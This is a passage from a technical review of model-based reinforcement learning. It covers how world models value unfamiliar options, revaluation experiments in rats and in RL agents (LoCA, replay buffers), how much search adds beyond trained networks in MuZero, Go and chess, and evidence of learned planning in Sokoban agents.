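The action a doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The model has become a forecast of the expert's behaviour, so a planner that evaluates a different action still gets the usual outcome. Nam and colleagues looked for this by keeping the state fixed, swapping in other actions and measuring how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was narrow. We would expect this low sensitivity if the explanation were right, but it doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong. Agreement within an ensemble would also be weak evidence of accuracy, since every member could learn the same shortcut.

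The last column shows that, with true positions, the model handled both avoidance tasks better than the tasks it had trained on. An action moves the agent through free space in much the same way wherever the block is, so the model can recombine what it has learned. When objects touch, the effect of an action depends on how everything is arranged. Nam and colleagues show that a model can predict a new combination if each quantity depends on only a few inputs, the model has learned that dependence correctly, and those inputs stay within the range of the training data. Some options that the agent has never taken meet these conditions, so a good model should be able to value them.

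### Ranking policies is easier than searching

Robotics researchers also use world models to estimate how well a policy would do without running it on a real robot, and the best estimates are very accurate. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.010 across seven Push-T policies, on a score from 0 to 1 for how well the block covers its target. Two versions of DriftWorld had errors of 0.020 and 0.031.

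Less familiar behaviour is harder to value accurately. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to the actions of a robot policy that had supplied part of the training data. Its world model significantly overestimated how well the noisy versions would do, although it ranked them correctly. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares two models on three tasks and three policies, and both made the tasks look easier than they were. Extra training brought one model closer to the real ranking, but it still made the tasks look too easy. The comparison is rough because it used only five real attempts for each task and policy.

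The ranking can also go wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) covers three robot policies on 17 tasks. With only two sampling steps per prediction, models trained only on reconstruction ranked one pair of policies in the wrong order. Models whose training also took account of change over time kept the real order.

A model that overrates every policy by the same amount can still rank them perfectly. But an agent at the fork is comparing a familiar corridor with an unfamiliar hall, and its model may overrate only the hall. A planner also considers far more candidates than these tests do. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the planner scored 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, so it had thousands of chances to find one that the model overrated.

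### Trying the unfamiliar action

The most direct remedy is to take the action and see what happens. Dyna-Q+ rewards actions that the agent hasn't tried for a long time. Newer methods give a bonus where the model predicts badly or the models in an ensemble disagree, and some use the model to plan a route there. The agent then collects data where the model is uncertain, which reduces the uncertainty.

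What the agent tries matters as well as how much it tries. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a world model that learned from a robot playing with objects on its own. The researchers tested it on 18 policies, with 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones for each, and its predictions of how the policies would fail broadly matched the real failures. The comparison models tended to predict familiar outcomes or unrealistic motion for interactions that were rare in their training data. But a model that learned from humans playing with the objects did worst, perhaps because their play differed too much from what the policies did.

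Exploration can't settle every case in advance, because some actions can't be undone. An agent that opens a door and finds nothing can open another on its next visit, but the owner in Fisher's example can't develop the land to find out what development is worth and then get the choice back. To value an irreversible action before taking it, an agent has to rely on similar cases elsewhere, or on a model that generalizes beyond what the agent has done.

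## Do planners adapt faster when an option gains or loses its worth?

In a *revaluation test*, an experimenter changes the worth of an outcome and measures how soon the behaviour that leads to it changes. A planner with an up-to-date model should adapt at once, without first correcting a stored value. Psychologists ran these tests on rats long before AI researchers ran them on programs.

### Rats, levers and spoiled food

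In the early 1980s, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food and then gave them an aversion to the food. *Investigating habits* says Adams did this by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats then went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Rats with moderate training pressed less than before, while rats with extensive training kept pressing.

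The lever delivers no food during the test because a rat that tasted the food again could learn directly that pressing now has a bad result, as any model-free learner can. Without the food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes it ill. A stored value for pressing can't fall, because nothing has happened at the lever to lower it.

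In the usual control, described in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, half of the rats go through the same procedure with a food they never worked for, so general sickness or a loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Researchers have repeated the result many times, in people as well as animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had been earning than after the same time with another flavour.

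A failed devaluation test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation can make deliberate actions look like habits. If people still quite like a snack after it has been devalued, they have a good reason to keep working for it.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the rats' behaviour with the two kinds of computation this report compares. One system, associated with the prefrontal cortex, searches a tree of possible consequences. The other, associated with the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper brain region, reads stored values. The brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Search makes better use of limited experience, so it should control behaviour early in training.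 Stored values need many repetitions to become accurate, but are then reliable and take little effort to use.

Lesion studies broadly support a division like this. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017), rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still respond to devaluation after extensive training, whereas rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum don't respond to it at all.

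### Storing where behaviour leads

An agent can pass the devaluation test without searching a tree. It can store a *successor representation*, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state later on if it goes on behaving as it does now. The agent stores rewards separately and multiplies the two:

```
v(s) = Σ_s' M(s,s') w(s')
```

M(s,s') is the expected number of future visits to s' starting from s, discounted for delay, and w(s') is the reward in s'. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is ten steps from food and always walks straight to it. M is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the food's reward drops from 1 to −1, the agent changes one entry in w, and its value for the starting point drops from 0.35 to −0.35. The values of all other states that lead to the food change at the same time.

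Russek and colleagues simulated several algorithms in mazes based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In one task, the agent explores an empty maze, and then the experimenter repeatedly places it on a square that now has a reward. In another, a barrier blocks the agent's usual route, and the agent learns about the barrier only from the square next to it. In a third, a large reward appears in a part of the maze that the agent has learned to walk away from. Before the test, the agent never walks from its usual starting point to the place that changed. The table shows whether each algorithm then chose the right route on its first attempt.

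| Algorithm | New reward in an explored maze | Blocked route | Larger reward on a neglected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values with one step of lookahead | no | no | no |
| Successor representation learned from experience | yes | no | no |
| Successor representation recomputed from a one-step model | yes | yes | no |
| Dyna-Q with too little replay | no | no | no |
| Dyna-Q with enough replay | yes | yes | yes |
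| Full planning | yes | yes | yes |

The ordinary successor representation fails on the blocked route because M still predicts visits to the squares behind the barrier. The agent can correct those predictions only by walking the route again. Recomputing M from a one-step model solves this problem, but M still depends on the agent's past choices. If the agent almost never turned left at some junction, M predicts almost no visits to anything on the left, so a large reward there adds almost nothing to the value of the squares before the junction, even if the agent has learned where the reward is and how to reach it.

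This failure matters for option value because an agent approaching a fork should value the approach by whichever branch turns out to be better. The successor representation instead computes that value from the branch the agent usually takes.

Dyna-Q can solve all three tasks because its simulated updates take the maximum over actions, including actions the agent has neglected. But it needs time to run enough of these updates between the change and the test. Full planning instead does this computation when the agent chooses.

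*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a similar test for people, without a maze. Participants see two sequences of three images, and each sequence ends in a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second image onwards, with either the rewards or the third images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two first images, which they haven't seen since the swap. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people have trouble with changed transitions and neglected routes, as the successor representation predicts.

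This isn't conclusive, because a planner could show part of the same pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes simulations of a planner that learns about transitions more slowly than about rewards. Such a planner could be slow to learn that a route is blocked, even though it doesn't store where its behaviour leads.

### The same test for programs

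van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned these experiments into a test for reinforcement learning programs. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two goals at opposite ends. The *variable goal* gives a reward of 4 at first and 1 later, and the *fixed goal* always gives 2. There is no other reward. A one-way passage surrounds the variable goal, so an agent that starts inside it can't get out to the rest of the environment. The test has three phases:

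1. The agent trains with the variable goal at 4 until its values, its model or both have stopped changing.
2. The reward drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the one-way passage, so it experiences the lower reward but sees nothing else.
3. The agent trains across the whole environment. At regular intervals the experimenters pause its learning, start it near the middle and check whether it heads for the fixed goal.

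The simplest version is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a discount factor of 0.97. Because 0.97²³ is about a half, the agent should go to the goal with twice the reward unless it is at least 23 steps further away. The variable goal gives twice the other goal's reward before the change and half of it afterwards, so a change at one end of the grid reverses the best direction almost everywhere.

The score measures how much training the agent needs in the last phase:

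```
regret = Σ_i (1 − f_i) · Δ
```

Here f_i is the share of attempts in test i that reach the fixed goal in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that fails every attempt for 10,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 10,000. An agent that goes the right way from the start of the last phase has a regret of zero.

The table gives the results in thousands. The middle column is for agents that learn the task from scratch with the variable goal already at 1.

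| Method | Learning from scratch | Adapting to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Full planning, with a model that learns a tenth as fast | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| Planning that updates only the current state | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| The same, with ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

Because its model is slow, full planning does worse than Q-learning when both start from scratch, but it still adapts without further training. Learning a task quickly and adapting quickly are therefore different abilities, and a comparison on a single task doesn't distinguish them. A planner that updates only the current state benefits much less from its model, and with ten times as many states it adapts slightly more slowly than Sarsa.

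Q-learning adapts more slowly than Sarsa even though it stores optimal values, which include option value. The Sarsa program here keeps a fading record of the states it recently passed through and updates all of them after each prediction error, whereas Q-learning updates one state at a time. Taking the maximum over actions affects which value an agent learns, but it doesn't make the agent learn that value any faster.

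### Models that assume the old behaviour

van Seijen and colleagues also tried models that predict several steps at once. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be after a given action and one more step of its usual behaviour. A five-step model includes four more steps of usual behaviour. The regret after the change was 1.68 thousand with a one-step model, 24.87 with a two-step model and 34.77 with a five-step model. From scratch, the order was the opposite, with 42.98 for one step, 40.25 for two and 34.51 for five.

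Even one step of old behaviour can do this much damage because it can cancel a step in a new direction. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the grid and used to walk towards the variable goal. If it considers a step the other way, the two-step model predicts that its habitual next step will take it back to where it started. Planning with this model can't combine two steps in the new direction, so the fixed goal's reward never reaches the middle of the grid. The successor representation has the same weakness over a longer range.

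MuZero's model predicts one step at a time, but it is trained on data from the agent's own behaviour and is less accurate outside that data. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The variable goal was to reach the hilltop, and the fixed goal was to come almost to rest at the bottom. Close to the top, every action pushed the car uphill, which acted as a one-way passage.

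Sarsa had a regret of 7.30 thousand after the change. MuZero's best setting had 2.24 thousand, less than a third of that, although it needed more training than Sarsa to learn the task from scratch (15.21 against 12.55). MuZero's result depended on how much random noise it added to the policy prior at the root of the search. Its regret was 5.93 thousand with a noise share of 0.1, 2.24 thousand with 0.2 and 4.35 thousand with 0.4. With 0.6 or more, MuZero no longer learned the right policy. Some noise may help because it makes the search consider actions that the old prior rejects. Doubling the simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference.

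The length of the trip may explain this. A car starting near the middle needs roughly 80 to 120 steps to reach either goal. MuZero searches afresh before every move, but each simulation adds at most one state to its search tree, so 50 simulations can't look more than 50 steps ahead. The search has to stop before it reaches the changed reward and rely on the critic's stored values. The critic learned the values of those middle positions when the hilltop reward was still 4, and the agent didn't revisit them while it was confined near the top.

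Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, also hold the critic partly responsible. They caution that although any regret above zero shows that the agent failed to adapt from the local experience alone, the amount of regret depends on how fast the agent relearns once it can go anywhere. Better exploration or a better representation can speed up that relearning without any planning, so MuZero's lead over Sarsa is fairly weak evidence that it plans its way to the new goal.

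### Planners that half adapt

To avoid this problem, Wan and colleagues tested agents from starting points all over the environment while still training them only near the variable goal. An agent passes if it scores close to the best possible in these tests both before and after the change, and fails otherwise.

The first experiment compared three planners that used tables, in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only the planner that used a one-step model and updated states chosen at random from the whole grid adapted. A planner that updated only its current state failed to adapt, as did one with a two-step model.

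Sarsa also failed, but earned more than the two planners that failed, which shows that adapting partly to a change can be worse than not adapting at all. Sarsa kept walking to the variable goal and collected the remaining reward of 1. The two planners had changed their values enough to stop going there, but not enough to go to the fixed goal, so they mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing.

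Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two planners that learn from images. PlaNet uses its learned model to search for a good sequence of actions, and DreamerV2 is a later version of Dreamer. Each controlled a two-part arm that could reach for either of two targets. Both mastered the original task but failed to adapt when it changed.

The cause was the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which the agents train their models. When the agents kept experience from before the change, the model learned from a mixture of old and new rewards. Clearing the buffer at the change let the model learn the new reward correctly, but it lost what it had learned about the rest of the environment. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

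One program, a version of Dyna with a linear model, did adapt on Mountain Car. Its inputs overlapped so little that learning about one part of the hill barely changed its predictions for the others. An earlier linear Dyna had failed because it planned from combinations of inputs that no real situation produces. Wan and colleagues' version planned from situations the agent had recently visited, and it came close to the best possible score. When they replaced the linear model with a neural network, the forgetting returned and the program failed again.

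### Deleting the right memories

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found a simple way to deal with both problems. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest recording when it is full, whereas theirs deletes the oldest recording from the same neighbourhood as the new one. New experience near the variable goal therefore replaces old experience from there, and recordings from everywhere else stay. The agent identifies neighbouring states with a separate network, trained on early random wandering to give similar codes to states one action apart.

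With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna-Q all adapted. On Mountain Car, the neural Dyna-Q needed only about 30,000 recordings, whereas it had failed with an ordinary buffer that held 4.5 million.

DreamerV2's reward predictions show what had gone wrong. After the change, the variable target gave a reward of 1, but with a large ordinary buffer the model predicted about 2.5. A model trained on equal numbers of old recordings, with a reward of 4, and new ones, with a reward of 1, would predict the same. Since 2.5 is more than the fixed target's reward of 2, a planner using this model should still choose the wrong target. If a share x of the recordings is old, the average reward is 1 + 3x, so the planner's preference changes only when x falls below a third. With a small ordinary buffer, the model predicted the variable target's reward correctly but no longer predicted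 the fixed target's. With the new buffer, it predicted the variable target's reward correctly and stayed accurate enough elsewhere for the agent to score well.

So these planners could adapt once their models were accurate, and much of their earlier failure came from the data. But the tests were fairly easy, because only rewards changed, random wandering was enough to explore the environment, and the arm needed only about 25 actions on average to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect that longer tasks may also require better planning.

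### Planning before each move or between moves

DreamerV2 plans between decisions and PlaNet plans before each one, so the timing of planning didn't determine whether an agent could pass. Alver and Precup compared the two approaches more directly and found that the results depended on the kind of program.

Alver and Precup started with small programs that used tables. The decision-time planner simulated a fixed policy after each possible next move, while the background planner, a form of Dyna-Q, kept planning until its values settled. Both began with a deliberately misleading model of the rewards. The decision-time planner did better at first, but Dyna-Q overtook it as the models improved. When the researchers moved the goal after 25 episodes, the decision-time planner again did better at first and Dyna-Q again overtook it.

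Dyna-Q keeps planning until it reaches the best plan under its model, so its performance depends more on the model's accuracy. The decision-time planner improves on its fixed policy by only one step, which limits how much a good model can help or a bad one can hurt. Just after a change, when the model is still out of date, a planner can do better by relying on it less.

With neural networks, the decision-time planner adapted better than the background planner. The agents learned to cross grids with randomly placed lava and then moved to grids with the layout turned on its side. The decision-time planner searched a few steps ahead and used a critic to evaluate the leaves. The background planner did worse the more simulated experience it used. Alver and Precup had emptied both agents' replay buffers at the switch, so stored experience from the old grids can't explain the difference. They attribute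 it to the background planner's learned model, which kept generating experience like that from the old grids. The planner then trained its stored values on this experience.

They also tested agents on the turned grids without training them there. The decision-time planner did significantly better at every density of lava, probably because it could still search on a new grid. The background planner had to use the values it already had.

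These neural experiments changed the layout but kept the goal's reward the same. The agents that adapted could also explore the new grids freely. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how agents cope with unfamiliar layouts than of how one changed reward affects distant decisions.

### Changing the options instead of the rewards

Devaluation and LoCA change what an outcome is worth without changing how many options the agent has. Blocking the route in Tolman's maze removes an option, and turning the lava grids changes many routes at once, but neither experiment measures how the value of having a choice changes. LoCA also tests only a loss, at a goal the agent already knows well, so it doesn't test whether an agent notices that an option it has neglected has become more valuable.

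Option value in the economists' sense is zero in LoCA's original grid, both before and after the change. Moves are deterministic, and a fully trained agent knows the reward at each goal before it sets off, so it learns nothing on the way that could change its decision.

An agent can therefore pass LoCA and still misjudge its options. PlaNet passed with the improved buffer, but it searches for a single sequence of actions, and planners of that kind undervalue the hall. Passing shows that an agent can adjust decisions made far from a reward when that reward changes. An agent needs this ability to keep its option values up to date, but it also has to compute those values correctly.

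The hall allows a more direct test. The agent first learns to choose the hall over the corridor's 0.6. The experimenter then changes something in the hall and lets the agent practise there, with no way back to the fork. Locking doors reduces the number of options. Scrambling the sign, so that it shows a random door, leaves all three doors open but makes the choice between them useless. The table shows what the agent should do when it returns to the fork.

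| Change in the hall | Value of the best door chosen in advance | Value of the hall | Option value | Better choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | hall |
| One door locked | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | hall |
| Two doors locked | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | corridor |
| Sign scrambled | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | corridor |

The prize is worth 1 in every case, and a door chosen in advance still yields 1/3 on average, so any correct change in behaviour at the fork must come from the change in option value.

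After practising with the scrambled sign, a full planner with an accurate model would take the corridor on its first return to the fork. Q-learning would have learned that each door is now worth about 1/3, but its stored value for entering the hall would still be 1. With α at 1/2, one more visit would lower that value to about 2/3, still above the corridor's 0.6, and a second would lower it to about 1/2. Q-learning would therefore waste two visits to the hall before switching to the corridor. Dyna-Q could make the same two corrections in simulation.

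A planner that scores fixed sequences would also take the corridor after the sign was scrambled, but it would have taken the corridor before then too. The experimenter would need to check that the agent chose the hall while the sign was reliable, and that it kept choosing the hall with one door locked.

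## How much does search add to what the trained network already knows?

AlphaZero and MuZero train their networks to imitate their own searches. If the trained network chooses just as well without a search, the agent has stored the value of its options, and searching was mainly a way to learn that value. One way to test this is to switch off the search in a trained agent and see how much worse it does.

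Suppose an agent in the hall always opens the right door when it searches, but only 90% of the time when it follows its trained policy alone, so that its expected return without search is 0.9. An agent that has to name a door in advance can expect 1/3, so the policy has stored (0.9 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or 85%, of the option value. The critic's estimate comes from visits in which search chose the door, so it would still be 1 with search turned off, which is too high.

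### Removing the search from MuZero

MuZero searches to compute training targets for its policy, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues built versions that search for only some of these purposes and compared them on eight tasks. The tasks were Go, Sokoban, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman), and control of three simulated bodies: Acrobot (a double pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance), a running cheetah and a standing humanoid. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

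The simplest version looked one step ahead to compute its training targets and never searched to choose an action. Its median score was 46.7, so an agent with very little planning got almost halfway. The table compares three versions that act without search when tested, to show the effect of adding deeper search during training.

| Task | Search for training targets | Search for gathering data | Both |
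|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9 by 9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Search at test time adds the remaining 9.7 points of the median, so on most of these tasks the network has already stored most of what search can find.

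Acrobot and Go fall far below the median, and the mean of the last column is only 81. In Acrobot the agent lost two thirds of its score without test-time search. In Go it won 72% of its games with search and 40% without it against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur. Sokoban's 88.1 also understates the effect of search, because without it the agent failed to solve 15% of levels, up from 3%.

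Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar pattern across Atari. Their trained agent played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, and improved only slightly with more simulations, up to about 100. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Longer searches helped much more in Go, where MuZero matched a search that used the exact rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

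These networks play well without search partly because they learned from search during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a comparable network on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning and no search, it learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score.

A network may also do well without search only because the test resembles its training. To check this, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply after that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but agents using it still scored well below agents trained on the new kind of maze. Even with a perfect model, the search relied on a policy and critic that didn't fit the new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues point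 out that if the policy and critic had fit, it is unclear whether the agent would have needed the model.

### Adding search to an agent that learned without it

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, which added search to MR.Q, a strong model-free agent. MR.Q learns a model only to help its network form useful internal representations, and doesn't use it to look ahead. In the experiment, the agent searched three steps ahead with that model and used the critic to estimate the value of the last state.

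Its score fell on 16 of 17 tasks. Its model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a later version of TD-MPC, and the same search raised TD-MPC2's score on 12 of the 17, so model inaccuracy doesn't explain the drop.

Chang and colleagues trace the problem to the critic. MR.Q trains its critic using the estimated value of the action the policy network would take next. Once search chooses the actions, the agent often takes a different one, so experience no longer corrects those estimates and they drift too high. The search then favours the actions whose value the critic overestimates. Breadth-first search made MuZero's performance collapse for a related reason, because it relied on the critic's estimates for actions the agent rarely took.

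*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the real gain from search is at least the gain the critic predicts, minus two penalties. One penalty grows as the search moves away from the agent's usual behaviour, and the other depends on the critic's errors.

Chang and colleagues fixed the problem by training ten critics and always using the lowest of their estimates. The table gives average scores, with the first row on a different scale from the others. The scores in the last column also reflect a few smaller changes to the agent.

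| Set of tasks | No search | Search added | Search with the lowest of ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Search now helps on three of the four sets. But taking the lowest estimate, like the cautious rule for ensembles of models, is likely to undervalue options the agent has rarely used.

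Search can also fail when the critic and the model are accurate. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states with ten actions in each, where one action leads onward and the other nine end any chance of reward. A planner that samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of including the right one. If the sequences are ten actions long, the chance is one in ten million. An agent that took the action with the highest stored value at each step would choose the right sequence every time.

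### Go and chess

Search adds far more in Go and chess, where researchers measure strength in Elo ratings. A player whose rating is d points above an opponent's can expect this share of the points from their games:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))
```

A lead of 200 points is worth about three games in four.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports a tournament that included AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that played only Go. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, its network was rated 3,055. If the Elo formula held over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Yet it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 using search, which was rated 3,144.

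The difference from Atari may arise partly because small errors add up in Go. A poor move can lose the whole game, whereas in many Atari games it loses a few points. A player who makes a losing mistake on 1% of moves has a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves without one. A network can therefore choose the right move nearly every time and still lose almost every game to a version of itself that also searches.

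Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

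By the formula, AlphaZero's value network would score about 6% against the full program, and Leela's about 7%. To choose a move with the value network, or critic, the program evaluates the position after each legal move, so it looks one move ahead. In both programs this worked better than following the policy. In MuZero's Sokoban agent, picking the action with the highest value did much worse than following the policy. How reliable the critic is on unlikely moves evidently depends on the game and the training.

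Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much of a search program's skill a network can store. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took nearly 9,000 days of computing time. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after each move. The resulting program plays the move with the highest prediction.

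The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In the tournament with the other programs it was rated 2,299, about the same as Leela's policy network. These two ratings aren't comparable because they come from different pools of players. Stockfish, at the setting that supplied the training data, was rated 2,711 in the same tournament, so the network would be expected to score about 9% against it. Increasing the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can store a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish's search, but not yet a perfect one.

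Very little of this performance comes from memorised positions. The network solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles in its test, and only 1.3% of those puzzles had appeared in the training data. A table like Dyna-Q's can supply a value only for a state the agent has already met, whereas this network has to compute a value for each new position, though in a single pass.

Later networks are stronger still. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents networks designed to play well rather than to imitate an existing engine. One of them recognises a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. A short search has trouble proving that a position is a fortress, because nothing decisive happens within the moves it examines. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Leela's BT4 network plays at grandmaster level with its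 policy alone and won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100.

The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings on 19 April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. These ratings come from games between engines, so subtracting a Lichess rating from them wouldn't measure what search adds.

### Paying for strength in training or at each move

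An agent that has stored more should need less search to play equally well. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models with a 64-node search tree, varying the model size, training time and board size (from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9). Jones then tested snapshots of the 9 by 9 models with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

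Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the computation at test time. If an agent needed 225 units of computation per move, one with ten times the training would need about 15, and one with a hundred times would need about 1. No further reduction is possible once the search has shrunk to a single node, because the network is then choosing moves without searching ahead.

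Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at test time than in training, because a search has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions the agent might meet. But training happens once and search is repeated at every move, so training takes less computation overall for an agent that will play the same game many times.

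That calculation assumes that the game stays the same, as it did for Jones's agents. If the rules change, the agent may have to repeat much of its training to update what it stored, while a search can use the new rules as soon as its model includes them. Two agents with equal ratings can therefore differ greatly in how well they adapt when an option loses its value.

### Networks that learn to plan by themselves

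So far, "without search" has meant without a search program outside the network, but a network may still look ahead internally. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) explored whether standard model-free training could produce this. It introduced a network called DRC, which passes the board through a stack of memory layers several times before each move, with each pass called a *tick*. DRC has no separate model or search procedure, so any planning it does must be learned.

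DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they do better when they get extra time to compute. This suggests planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb could also explain it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside one of these agents to find out. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those evaluations when it acts.

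Bush and colleagues first tried to read the agent's plan. For each square of the board, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to answer from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network keeps for that square. These did far better than probes given only the board, so much of the work of predicting the agent's moves had already happened inside the network. When the probes' answers were drawn as arrows, they usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

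Next they changed the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the numbers for the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction of the long route to the numbers at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size.

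| What the change was meant to redirect | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The patterns therefore help to cause the agent's behaviour. If they had been a by-product, changing them would have had no such effect.

The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves of a level, the plan they decoded matched its later moves more and more closely over the 15 extra ticks this gave it. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time only once it represented these plans well.

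The agent seems to extend several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to drop a route that turns out to be blocked. In some examples it revised its plan after a wall appeared or disappeared. This evidence is weaker because it rests on selected examples rather than a count.

Two related studies describe part of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict a network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. Their agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more ticks of computation before it had to commit to a push, and they showed that training encourages this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found connections in the network that encode how each action changes a position.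 These connections form part of a learned model, although the network was not explicitly trained to learn one. When a route fails, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in Minipacman and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban is also deterministic and the whole board is visible, so a fixed sequence of moves is enough of a plan. These experiments don't test whether such a network could plan to open a different door for each sign.

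### Look-ahead in a single pass

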